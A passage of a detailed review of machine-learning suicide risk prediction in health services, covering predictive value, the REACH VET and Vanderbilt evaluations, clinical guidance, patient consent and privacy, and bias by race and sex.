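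Even a likelihood ratio of 10 gives very different PPVs in different groups:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after psychiatric discharge | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 16.9% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% |

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to use for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. Their data also seem to contain an error that makes the models look better than they are. They list a PPV of 13.9% and a specificity of 100% for the random forest that Coley and colleagues trained on millions of mental health visits, which is hard to believe given its AUC of 0.81. A PPV of 13.9 per 10,000 would almost exactly fit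 a cut-off at the top 5% of visits.

### The dispute over false positives

Critics of risk prediction often cite a 1983 study by the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny. He classified 803 of 4,800 men admitted to a Houston veterans' hospital as high risk. Over five years, 30 of the 803 died by suicide, so 96.3% of the warnings were false positives. Another 37 men in the lower-risk group also died by suicide. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) argues that later studies have had the same problem, and that services should give good care to everyone instead of sorting patients by risk.

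One reply is that a small group can account for a large share of the deaths. According to *The Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers (Army STARRS)*, a 2018 review, 52.9% of the suicides among American soldiers after psychiatric hospital stays followed the 5% of stays with the highest predicted risk. Nielssen and colleagues cite the same study for the opposing view, because only 1.3% of those high-risk stays were followed by suicide. A programme for the top 5% would reach about ten times as many of the people who later died by suicide as one of the same size that chose at random from these patients, but nearly 99% of its places would still go to people who didn't die by suicide.

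The army result was based on only 68 suicides, and suicides were less concentrated in the highest-risk group among veterans. Kessler and colleagues found that the 5% of VA psychiatric stays with the highest predicted risk accounted for 22.4% of suicides over the following year, and that 1.2% of those stays were followed by a suicide (the PPV). They had expected that the army's richer personnel data might be hard to match.

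Suicide attempts are also much more common than deaths. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, a 2018 study of seven American health systems, 5.4% of the patients in the top 5% of predicted risk attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. If responding to a warning can prevent attempts as well as deaths, judging the response by the death rate alone leaves out most of its possible benefit. The true attempt rate may be higher, because many attempts are never coded in medical records.

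A third reply is that the false positives may themselves be at higher risk. In *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski used surveys of Norwegian adolescents from 1992 and 1994. They trained a model to identify which teenagers had already attempted suicide by 1992. Among those who had not, the teenagers it flagged were between 2.96 and 7.22 times as likely as the others to report a first attempt over the next two years. The ratio was highest at the strictest cut-off.

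This is good evidence that a wrong label can still identify someone at risk, but it is a weaker answer to the critics than it seems. Haghish's false positives were errors about the teenagers' pasts. Some of those teenagers later attempted suicide, and a forecasting study would have counted them as true positives. A raised relative risk is also compatible with a tiny PPV. In the example of 100,000 patients, flagged patients die by suicide at 3.4 times the rate of unflagged patients, yet the PPV is still one in 1,900. The survey also relied on teenagers' own reports of attempts, so it provides no evidence about deaths or about models that read notes.

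The army review offers more direct support. The hospital stays rated highest-risk were also followed by a disproportionate share of accidental deaths, suicide attempts and readmissions, so some of the people the model wrongly flagged for suicide did come to serious harm.

### How low a PPV is too low?

The answer depends on what the flag triggers. Suppose that acting on a warning does good worth $B$ for someone who would otherwise have the outcome, and costs $H$ for someone who would not. Acting is worthwhile when the patient's risk is above

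$$p = \frac{H}{H+B}$$

$H$ is small for a phone call, so $p$ can be very low, but $H$ is large for detention in hospital. At the PPV of 1.2% that Kessler and colleagues found, a hospital that detained everyone flagged would hold 82 people who would not have died by suicide that year for each one who would.

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues estimated these thresholds in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021). They simulated American primary care patients and counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost at most $150,000 for each year of healthy life gained.

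| Response to a flag | Cost per patient | Reduction in attempts | PPV needed, attempts | PPV needed, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and follow-up calls | $96 | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | $1,088 | 53% | 1.7% | 0.15% |

At the threshold for phone calls, 10,000 flagged patients would include about 79 who attempt suicide in the next year, 7 of whom would die. If the calls work as assumed, they would prevent about 13 attempts and one death. Including a $76 assessment for each patient, the programme would cost roughly $1.7 million before any savings. People can disagree about whether that is a good use of money, but a PPV far below 1% doesn't settle the question.

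Ross and colleagues compare these figures with the risk levels at which other preventive treatments are offered. American guidelines recommend offering bone-strengthening drugs when the yearly risk of a hip fracture is above 0.3%, and most of those patients would not have had a fracture that year either. Three existing suicide models had PPVs of 0.1% to 0.3% for deaths or 2% to 6% for attempts. These values are high enough to justify phone calls to patients, and some are high enough to justify therapy.

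The weakest assumption is that the calls work. Most of the evidence comes from people who had sought help in an emergency department, often after an attempt. At the time, there was no evidence for outpatients flagged by a model. If the calls were half as effective, the PPV needed for deaths would double to 0.14%, and a model at the bottom of the existing range would no longer meet it.

PPV is also an average over everyone flagged. A group with a PPV of 0.2% may include a few people with a 2% risk and many with a 0.05% risk, which is too low for a call to meet the standard. A health service needs calibrated probabilities for individual patients to set the cut-off below which a call is not worthwhile.

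Nielssen and colleagues would object that if a response is harmless and effective, withholding it from patients with low scores is hard to justify. Ross's thresholds suggest they are right about some patients. About 0.48% of patients die by suicide within a year of psychiatric discharge, well above the PPV needed for either phone calls or therapy to be cost-effective. On these figures, a hospital could justify offering both to everyone it discharges, without a model. In primary care, the yearly rate is about 0.015%, so calling everyone would not be cost-effective, and a model could help decide whom to call. A model could also help a hospital allocate something scarcer than phone calls, such as the intensive case management that Kessler's team had in mind.

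## What happens when clinicians are shown the score?

The two best-known systems that alert clinicians to suicide risk, REACH VET and Vanderbilt's VSAIL (Vanderbilt Suicide Attempt and Ideation Likelihood), use only structured data. No forecasting model based on notes appears to be in routine use, so we have to infer the effects of showing clinicians note-based warnings mostly from the effects of other kinds of warning.

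Vanderbilt researchers have at least tested whether notes would improve VSAIL. *Applying Network Analysis and Supervised Learning to Electronic Clinical Notes* describes models that predict suicide attempts within 30 days of a hospital visit. On 240,000 patients, average precision (a close relative of the precision-recall AUC) was 0.19 with structured data, 0.33 with notes and 0.41 when the researchers combined the two models' predictions. Most big studies have found far smaller gains. But the researchers identified attempts from billing codes, so some of the attempts the models predicted may be follow-up codes for an earlier attempt that the notes already described.

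### What REACH VET changed

When REACH VET flags a veteran, a coordinator informs the patient's clinician, whose response may include a safety plan (a written plan for getting through a crisis). McCarthy and colleagues report that clinicians reviewed the care of 46% of flagged patients in March 2017 and 88% in December 2018. By then staff tried to contact 86% of flagged patients and reached 71% of those, or about 61% of everyone flagged.

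The programme's effect is hard to measure because the model tends to flag people when they are most unwell. A patient who has just had several psychiatric admissions will probably have fewer in the next six months, even without intervention. To allow for this, the team ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015 to find patients it would have flagged before the programme existed. They also followed patients just below the cut-off, between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%, in both periods. The table shows the change in psychiatric admissions per patient from the six months before selection to the six months after.

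| Period | Top 0.1% | Just below the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before REACH VET | -0.72 | -0.57 | -0.16 |
| During REACH VET | -0.77 | -0.55 | -0.22 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would have estimated that REACH VET prevented 0.77 admissions per patient. Comparing all four groups gives 0.06, or 0.08 after adjusting for age and sex, which is about one admission prevented for every 13 to 17 patients flagged. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

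The other changes in care were also small. Flagged patients completed about 0.3 more outpatient appointments over six months and had slightly fewer emergency visits. They were more likely to receive a new safety plan.

The share of patients with a documented suicide attempt also fell, by a headline figure of 5 percentage points after adjusting for age and sex and by 2 points without adjustment. The 2-point figure is safer because it is unclear why adjusting for age and sex alone would more than double an effect measured on the same patients over time. The groups' attempt rates were also following slightly different trends before anyone was flagged, which weakens the comparison. However, staff who watch patients more closely may record attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide part of any real reduction.

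The evaluation found no effect on deaths. Within six months of being flagged, 84 of 30,288 patients died by suicide (0.28%), compared with 0.25% of the patients whom the model would have flagged earlier. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, added patients flagged up to June 2021 and followed some of them for two years. They calculated how much higher the suicide rate was above the cut-off than just below it, then checked whether that ratio changed once the programme began:

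| Time since selection | Ratio before REACH VET | Ratio during REACH VET | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.18 (0.83 to 1.69) |
| 12 months | 1.34 | 1.68 | 1.25 (0.94 to 1.67) |
| 24 months | 1.58 | 1.46 | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |

An effect below 1 would mean the programme was associated with fewer suicides. All three intervals include 1, and the two-year result is compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. Dent and colleagues estimate they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year, but they had fewer than 250,000 for that analysis. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but the 12-month interval makes a large reduction in the first year unlikely, unless the groups had changed in ways the comparison missed.

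Dent and colleagues point out that people who die by suicide tend to be older and physically sicker than people who survive an attempt, and are more often male, so a programme could help one group more than the other. A simpler explanation is that a phone call and, on average, a third of an extra appointment are not much treatment for people at such high risk.

### Pop-ups in three Vanderbilt clinics

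When a patient checks in for an appointment, VSAIL estimates their risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. The hospital first ran it without showing anyone the scores. One in 23 patients flagged in that test later reported suicidal thoughts (VUMC News, *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics*, 2025), and one in 271 later attempted suicide (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, 2021).

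*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised trial in three neurology clinics. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, raise suicide risk, but these clinics did not routinely screen everyone. Over six months, VSAIL estimated a risk of 2% or more for 596 of 7,732 visits, about 8%. The record system randomly assigned each of these visits to one of two alerts. One was a pop-up window that the clinician had to deal with, and the other was a line reading "elevated suicide risk score" in the panel beside the patient's details, which the clinician could easily ignore.

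| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Passive alert (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up clearly worked better, with a rate of decisions to screen about 11 times higher. (The article says 18 times higher, but that is the ratio of the odds.) However, the main outcome was only a click in the alert, and in 58 of the 121 cases the reviewers found no written assessment afterwards. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without recording the answers, and others may have clicked just to close the window.

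The year before, clinicians in the same clinics documented an assessment at 8% of comparable visits without any alert. At that rate, the passive group would have had about 24 assessments, but it had only 11. It seems unlikely that a discreet line of text discouraged clinicians from asking about suicide. The trial may instead have missed assessments by clinicians who never clicked on the alert, in which case the true figure for pop-ups could also be higher than 22%.

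The trial provides almost no evidence on whether patients benefited. In the 30 days after these visits, the researchers found no recorded suicidal thoughts, attempts, psychiatric admissions or emergency visits for mental health in either group. Walsh and colleagues designed the trial to measure clinicians' behaviour, and it was far too small to detect a change in attempts. It also had no randomised group without an alert.

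The absence of events raises doubts about the scores. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so if the model had been well calibrated for these patients, about 20 of the visits should have been followed by an attempt. At the rate of suicidal thoughts seen in the silent test, there would also have been about 26 cases of those. Some events may have gone unrecorded because patients went to other hospitals or told nobody. But *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* describes the original training data as 3,250 patients who had attempted suicide and 12,695 who had not, and training on such a high proportion of cases inflates a model's probabilities unless someone corrects them. A neurologist who read "3%" literally would have been badly misled, though the score might still have ranked patients usefully.

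### How well do clinicians predict attempts?

A score is only worth showing if it adds to the clinician's own judgment. The largest recent test of this comes from Mass General Brigham, where clinicians complete a structured suicide risk assessment and then rate the patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. Kate Bentley and her colleagues compared those ratings with later emergency visits for suicide attempts. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarises the results for 89,957 patients and 2,577 clinicians. The AUCs below are for attempts within 90 days.

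| Setting | Attempted suicide within 90 days | Clinician's rating | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Clinicians did worst in emergency departments, where suicide attempts were most common. Many patients there come in because of a crisis, so the obvious warning signs don't distinguish one patient from another.

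The machine-learning models used the 87 items that the clinicians themselves had filled in, so the useful information was already in the assessment, and the overall rating failed to capture much of it. This is encouraging for predicting risk from notes, which also relies on information clinicians have already recorded. But the 87 items came from a form with set questions, and the same facts would be harder to extract from ordinary sentences.

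The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians. They could choose from only four ratings, and when two patients both get "low", the AUC counts the pair as half right even if the clinician thought one was in more danger. A model that gives each patient a precise probability has almost no ties. Clinicians also act on their ratings. If a doctor rates a patient as high risk and admits her, and the admission prevents an attempt, the rating counts as a mistake. The model has an advantage because it learns from outcomes that already include the effects of such decisions.

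At Vanderbilt, face-to-face screening combined with the VSAIL model predicted suicide risk better than either did alone. During screening, patients can report what happened that week, and the model can use years of records that nobody has time to read during an appointment.

### A Dutch provider builds its own model

GGzE, a mental health provider in the southern Netherlands that treats about 17,000 patients a year, has tried to build a model that uses both structured data and notes to predict suicide incidents within a month among hospital patients with severe mental illness. It used records from 5,044 people. Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues (2026) followed the work in *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*.

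The developers' first difficulty was deciding what to predict. GGzE defined an incident as a death by suicide or an attempt with some intention to die, but its two registers had different totals because the one kept by the medical director's office included only severe cases. The developers included every incident, which gave the model more examples, but clinicians thought even the larger total was too low. Some staff had probably not filed reports. In milder cases, they may not have known whether the patient had wanted to die, and data cleaning cannot resolve that uncertainty.

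The team then searched the staff's daily reports for missing incidents. The program found plenty of text about suicide but could not pick out actual events, because of negations, indirect wording and a template question about whether the patient had expressed suicidality that day. Labelling even a small set of reports by hand took three days, which was too slow for a model that needed regular retraining. The team therefore recommended that the new record system include a structured field for suicide incidents, in the form of a tick-box.

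Many of the predictors that clinicians considered important were not recorded in a usable form. The developers estimated a patient's social network from the contacts listed in the file. They measured the quality of the relationship with the therapist by how many lead practitioners the patient had during a hospital stay, a number that reflects staff rotas at least as much as the relationship.

Clinicians expected the best predictors to come from GGzE's own suicide questionnaire. The protocol required clinicians to complete it for every patient at least once a year, but the team found a recent questionnaire in only 21.95% of cases. Clinicians suspected that colleagues filled it in mainly when they were already worried about a patient, which would bias the model. Questionnaires were missing more often for patients under 18, although incidents were about as common among them as among older patients.

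Free text was more useful for tracking how patients were doing. Daily reports were more negative in tone for patients with a suicide incident than for other patients, especially in the most recent entries. This seems to conflict with Dimambro's finding that emotional language added almost nothing beyond word counts, possibly because Dimambro's team averaged the scores across all of a patient's notes, while GGzE could see the tone change from day to day. But Hummel and colleagues take the result from an internal presentation and don't report its size, so it is only a promising lead.

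The developers suggested using the model to choose which patients should get the questionnaire. The clinical experts refused because they didn't want an unfinished algorithm to replace an established check. They agreed instead that the system would prompt the clinician to complete a questionnaire if the tone of the reports worsened and the patient had no recent one. This is safer because a false alarm only takes some staff time, and if the system misses a warning, the patient still gets the same care as before.

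GGzE has not yet used the model in care. The model's developers judged it accurate enough for a pilot, but the clinicians also wanted any alarm to come with the reason the patient's risk was high.

### How a score can mislead a clinician

Clinicians who see too many warnings start to dismiss them unread, a problem called alert fatigue. It was probably mild in the Vanderbilt trial, where 71 clinicians received 289 pop-ups over six months, or about four each. A family doctor who saw 25 patients a day and got a pop-up at 8% of visits would get two a day, nearly all for patients who would not attempt suicide. After a few months, the response rate might be much lower than 42%. Passive alerts don't interrupt clinicians, but at Vanderbilt hardly anyone acted on them.

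Hummel and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that clinicians may trust a tool over other information and gradually lose some of their own skill. Clinicians may also notice a score mainly when it agrees with them. If a psychiatrist already believes that a patient is safe, a low score could lead them to end the assessment too soon.

Treating unflagged patients as safe is dangerous. Harris and colleagues found that REACH VET's model had not flagged 98.1% of the VA patients who died by suicide. Even a programme that saved everyone it flagged would have prevented only about 2% of those deaths. Clinicians can therefore infer almost nothing about a patient's safety from the absence of a flag. A system that shows only high scores is less likely to give false reassurance than one that labels everyone else "low risk".

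A score from a model that reads notes could come with a better explanation than a score based on codes. The patient's own psychiatrist usually already knows about a depression diagnosis and two emergency visits, but may not know that a physiotherapist at another clinic wrote that the patient had started giving away his tools. The psychiatrist can ask the patient about this and, unlike a probability, it may suggest what to do.

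A sentence quoted from the notes beside a score may not be what produced the score, just as a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. A vivid quotation could make a clinician trust a poor model.

### Are the models ready?

In a JAMA Psychiatry opinion article, *Suicide Risk Models Are Ready—Our Health Systems Are Not*, Xiao, Walsh and colleagues (2026) argue that the models are advancing faster than the shared infrastructure health systems need to evaluate, choose and maintain them. They propose a federated framework to close the gap. In federated arrangements, each organisation usually keeps its own data and shares methods or results. Walsh also led the Vanderbilt trial.

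They are right that many hospitals could not easily do this alone. GGzE had two data scientists, two conflicting registers and a record system it was about to replace. But "ready" is too strong if it means that showing clinicians the scores helps patients. The best evidence so far is a small, uncertain reduction in attempts at the VA and a trial that changed what neurologists clicked on.

English guidance takes nearly the opposite position. *Self-harm* (2024), a clinical guideline for the health service from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), advises staff not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. It gives the same advice about sorting patients into low, medium and high risk. It recommends that staff instead assess what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

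That guideline covers people who have harmed themselves, and NICE says following it is not mandatory. In 2025, NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extended the same advice to all mental health practitioners in England. It argues mainly that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, so a fixed risk category is soon out of date. It also reports that 80% of the people in contact with mental health services who die by suicide had been rated as low or no risk at their last contact.

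That figure is alarming, and it shows that a low rating is a terrible reason to refuse someone care. But it doesn't prove that the ratings contain no information. Suppose staff rate 95% of all patients as low or no risk. If 80% of the deaths occur among them, the other 5% of patients account for 20% of the deaths, and their risk is nearly five times that of the patients rated low or no risk.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, criticise how NICE reached its recommendations. NICE had asked about the benefits and harms of risk assessment, including tools based on machine learning, but its review included only two studies. Both compared how well different kinds of staff predicted repeated self-harm using their own judgement, so neither tested the effect of a prediction model. The committee relied mainly on its members' experience and saw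 no need to recommend more research. It feared that services would use low scores to deny care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that concern but point out that clinicians also deny care without a tool, and nobody has measured which happens more often.

Fazel helped develop several of these tools and has declared that interest. NICE's review also left out evidence that supports its position. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk* summarises research in which most scales used after self-harm did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse. Those scales were mostly short checklists, though, and a model built from thousands of records could do better or fail in other ways.

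The two sides disagree more about using scores to offer extra care than about using them to refuse it. Seyedsalehi and Fazel don't want untested models in clinics, and no one in this dispute defends discharging a patient because of a low score. REACH VET uses high scores only to add to a patient's usual care. Taken literally, the NICE advice would rule this out too, because the score determines who is offered the extra care. The evidence is weak both for such a broad ban and for the claim that the extra care saves lives. In their 2024 guidance, the US VA and Department of Defense left the question open and made it a research priority.

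A trial in three American health systems should provide better evidence. In *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues (2025) plan to introduce a risk model in mental health clinics and measure its effect on suicide attempts. In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic eventually gets the model, but at a randomly assigned time, so researchers can compare clinics that have it with clinics still waiting. This model also uses structured data, so a good result would support showing clinicians a score but would not establish that notes improve it.

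### Asking everyone, or asking often

A health service could also ask every patient about suicide instead of using a model. Parkland Health, a large public health system in Dallas, began doing this in February 2015. Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026) reports on 5.2 million visits and admissions from the five years on either side of the change. Staff identified suicide risk at 0.7% of visits and admissions before universal screening and 3.5% afterwards. In outpatient clinics, the share rose from 0.04% to 1.6%.

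Part of that rise may have other causes. The study counted visits, so a patient who came often could be counted many times, and the 2018 closure of a nearby psychiatric facility sent more patients to Parkland. The rate among Spanish-speaking patients stayed below 1%, which suggests that translating a question can change how patients answer it. Staff identified more people at risk, but these figures don't show whether fewer patients attempted suicide.

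Screening everyone creates a lot of follow-up work. If half of the 5.2 million visits came after the change, a 3.5% positive rate means about 91,000 positive results in five years, or 50 a day. A Parkland clinician told MDedge that cost and workload had been minimal because only the patients at highest risk get the most expensive help. A smaller hospital with no psychiatrist on call might find the follow-up much harder.

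Universal screening reaches people with sparse records, who would be hard for any model to score. But it depends on patients answering honestly when asked, and most of the VA patients who died by suicide after a screening question had answered no. Notes might help identify some of these patients, if a relative or another clinician had described something the patient denied.

Notes and screening answers also go out of date, a weakness that frequent phone surveys address. The Harvard psychologist Matthew Nock and his team send short surveys to the smartphones of high-risk adults and adolescents. According to FAS Current's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026), the team forecast 75% of suicide attempts and 87% of suicide-related crises in the week before they happened.

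Those percentages are sensitivities, so they don't show how many other people the surveys would flag. Suppose 1,000 people take part and four attempt suicide in a given week. The surveys would identify three of the four, but with a specificity of 90% they would also produce about 100 false alarms that week and about 100 more the next. Someone would have to respond to every alarm, including at weekends.

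Phone surveys also work only if patients keep answering. GGzE considered collecting daily information directly from its patients but decided this was impractical because many were too ill or unwilling to cooperate. Phone surveys may suit people who have just left hospital and agree to take part for a few months, but they cannot find patients nobody has thought to enrol. A program that reads existing notes could find those patients without asking them for anything.

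## What could go wrong for patients, and who answers for it?

Researchers trained and tested these models on patients' notes without asking the patients. The 2014 and 2026 studies of veterans both had ethics approval to do this. Poulin and colleagues obtained a waiver of consent because their research was entirely retrospective. For Dimambro and colleagues, a VA review board decided that the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, did not require consent for a study of existing records.

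### The case for and against waivers

Patients who have died can't consent to the use of their notes, and the study is impossible without those notes. The Common Rule covers only living people, so legally the question of consent concerned only the controls. Asking the controls for consent would bias the sample if veterans who distrust the VA refused more often, because the model would then learn least about them. Research on old notes changes nobody's care, so the main risk is to privacy.

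A patient who tells a therapist about childhood abuse does so to get treatment, and may not expect a data scientist to process it years later. Notes also contain other people's secrets, such as a brother's drinking. A research waiver lets researchers use the notes without consent, and American privacy law generally doesn't require consent when a health service runs a finished model as part of ordinary care. A patient could therefore be scored every month without having agreed at any stage.

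A community can sometimes consent to research in a way that individuals cannot. The study in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024) had a waiver of individual consent, but the White Mountain Apache Tribe approved it through its health board and tribal council.

*Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* (2020), by Ford, Oswald and colleagues, provides some evidence on what the public wants. It describes a British citizens' jury of 18 people who spent three days on the question. The jurors supported sharing medical data but were more cautious about free text than about structured data, and preferred to have a computer extract the information. They wanted patients to know how their data is used and to have a clear way to opt out. The jurors were not a representative sample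 of the public, because there were only 18 of them and they had listened to experts, and they weren't asked about suicide scores.

### Why removing names is not enough

Software can delete names, addresses and dates from a note fairly reliably, but it is much harder to remove the life events that identify a patient. If a note said that a patient "drove the school bus until the crash last winter", it would contain no name, but anyone in the town would know who it was.

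Wiest and colleagues did not need consent for their Dresden study because the notes had no personal identifiers. But they say they cannot share the notes because the information in them could compromise patients' privacy. A patient may still be recognisable from a note that doesn't name them.

Because suicide is rare, patients who die by it are easier to identify. Harris and colleagues counted an average of 179 suicides a month among VA patients across about 150 facilities, or little more than one per facility. The hospital and month of a death may therefore be enough to identify the person. Their data agreement barred them from reporting any count below 10. Haroz's team had a similar rule for counts of 10 or less, but their table still includes a category with one person in it.

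Small datasets increase the privacy risk because each patient contributes more of what a model learns. Many of the words in the Durkheim Project's rules occurred in only a few patients' notes. If one of those words was the unusual name of a man's illness, a neighbour who saw the published list might recognise him and learn that he had died by suicide. A language model trained on a few hundred notes could also memorise whole sentences and later reproduce them. Dimambro's team kept only words that appeared in at least 100 notes, which removes most personal details. Counting patients would be safer than counting notes, because some veterans have more than 100 notes each.

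Wiest's team ran their model on a hospital computer, so no note left the building. This avoids sending psychiatric records to an outside company, but it doesn't give patients a say in how their notes are used or stop a curious employee from looking up a colleague's score.

### How missing records become low scores

A model often cannot distinguish a patient who has no problems from one whose problems are missing from the record. If a veteran's depression, recent psychiatric stay and recent suicide attempt are in another hospital's records but not the VA's, the first REACH VET model would put his odds of suicide at about a quarter of what they should be.

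Some people get no score. Only 38% of the veterans who died by suicide in 2021 used VA care, according to Harris and colleagues. FOX 5 DC's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026) reports that, in the VA's 2026 annual report, suicide rates fell among veterans enrolled in VA care and rose among those not enrolled.

Access to care differs by race, so missing records can make a model less accurate for some groups than for others. Yates Coley's team tested two models on nearly 14 million mental health visits to seven American health systems. Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) reports that for one model, the 5% of visits with the highest scores included nearly half of the suicides among white patients but only about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

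The researchers suggest three causes. These patients have more trouble getting mental health care, and clinicians are less likely to diagnose them when they do get it. Officials may also record their suicides as accidents, which would train the model to rate similar patients as low risk.

AUC can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a model ranks Black patients correctly among themselves but gives all of them lower scores because their records are thinner. Its AUC within the group would be high, but hardly any of them would reach a cut-off set for the whole population.

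Poor performance in one group isn't inevitable. Haroz and colleagues tested two existing models at a health service where 94% of the patients analysed were American Indian or Alaska Native, and expected both to do badly. In predicting suicide attempts within 90 days, the Vanderbilt model had an AUC of 0.68, hardly better than existing screening at 0.66. But a model from a network of large health systems reached 0.81, even though only 1.1% of the visits in its original test were by American Indian patients. Neither model could have helped everyone, because half of the people who died by suicide had no visit in the previous 90 days at which staff could have acted on a warning.

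Other studies found different results, partly because their groups were very small. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, sensitivity for Black patients was sometimes zero, but one test included only one Black patient who attempted suicide and another only twelve. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks*, a 2026 study of people with PTSD who received opioids, found similar error rates for Black and white patients. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, accuracy varied by race and sex, but most confidence intervals overlapped.

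That evidence comes mainly from structured data. Yang and colleagues, who added facts from veterans' notes, found almost identical AUCs for Black and white veterans (0.639 and 0.641), but a lower AUC for women (0.586) than for men (0.645). They argue that adding social factors from codes and notes made the model fairer, because women's AUC rose by a larger percentage than men's. However, both rose by about 0.03, so the gap hardly changed. The gap is also uncertain. Women made up 8% of the patients, so the test set probably included no more than about 16 women who died by suicide, and the standard error of their AUC would be at least 0.07.

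### Was REACH VET unfair?

In The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, criticised REACH VET for favouring white men. It found that the model raised the scores of divorced and widowed men but not those of any group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and partner violence, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. The VA's head of suicide prevention, Matthew Miller, replied that the team had considered sexual trauma but that it wasn't among the strongest predictors.

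Miller may have been right about veterans as a whole and still have overlooked what predicts suicide among women. When nearly everyone who dies is a man, a factor that matters a great deal for women barely improves the model's overall accuracy, so a method that keeps only the strongest predictors will tend to drop it.

Military sexual trauma can even look protective when women make up a smaller share of the deaths than of the controls. In Dimambro's sample, 4.4% of the people who died by suicide had a record of such trauma, compared with 6.2% of controls. Women made up 4.2% of the deaths and 7.7% of the controls, and about one in three women and one in 50 men report such trauma to the VA. Even if trauma had no effect on suicide, those proportions would produce trauma rates of about 3.3% among the deaths and 4.4% among the controls, so the smaller share of women among the deaths probably explains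 most of the apparent protection. To avoid this error, a model has to estimate the effect of trauma separately for each sex.

REACH VET 2.0 includes both factors, which should help, but only when they appear in the patient's record. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* cites anonymous surveys indicating that more than two in three women may have experienced military sexual trauma, about twice the share who tell a VA clinician.

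The criticism about race is harder to assess. In Dimambro's sample, Black patients made up 5.4% of those who died by suicide and 11.7% of the controls, who had the same REACH VET percentiles. So at a given score, Black veterans had less than half the odds of a recorded suicide that other veterans had. By that measure, the old model overestimated their risk compared with white veterans, even though it added 0.58 for being white. Misrecorded suicides could account for some of the difference.

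REACH VET 2.0 leaves out race, which will probably put more Black veterans and fewer white veterans on its high-risk list. Two veterans with the same clinical history will get the same score whatever their race, but that score may correspond to different rates of recorded suicide in different racial groups. If those rates differ, no model can both give the two veterans the same score and make each score correspond to the same rate in every group.

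### When the note itself is unfair

Notes can also introduce a bias that codes lack, because clinicians describe some patients more harshly than others. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having at least one negative description in their notes. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* describes how colleagues can copy terms such as "drug addict" or "poor historian" from the record into later notes.

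In psychiatry, harsh wording is hard to separate from accurate reporting. In *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label sentences from the emergency notes of 29,005 patients as negative, neutral or positive from the patient's point of view. Patients whose notes had a larger share of negative sentences were more likely to be diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related disorder, and the odds of this diagnosis were highest for Black men with many such sentences. The team treats negative sentences as a measure of clinicians' bias. But an accurate description of paranoia or poor insight would also be unpleasant for a patient to read, so some of the link may reflect the illness.

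An experiment can separate the effect of a note's wording from that of its facts by changing only the wording. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) invented cases of four physical illnesses and added up to 21 stigmatising phrases, such as "is insisting that his pain is" in place of "still has". Test results and vital signs stayed the same. All nine language models tended to choose less intensive treatment when the wording was stigmatising, and a single sentence was enough to change their decisions. Giving the models more time to reason helped somewhat, and having them first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less.

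None of the cases concerned suicide, so they are a reason to test suicide models for bias, not evidence that the models are biased. Researchers could score the same note twice, once with "reports suicidal thoughts" and once with "claims to be suicidal", and compare the results. Deleting negative language would be a mistake, since the tone of notes at the Dutch provider GGzE seemed to worsen before suicide incidents.

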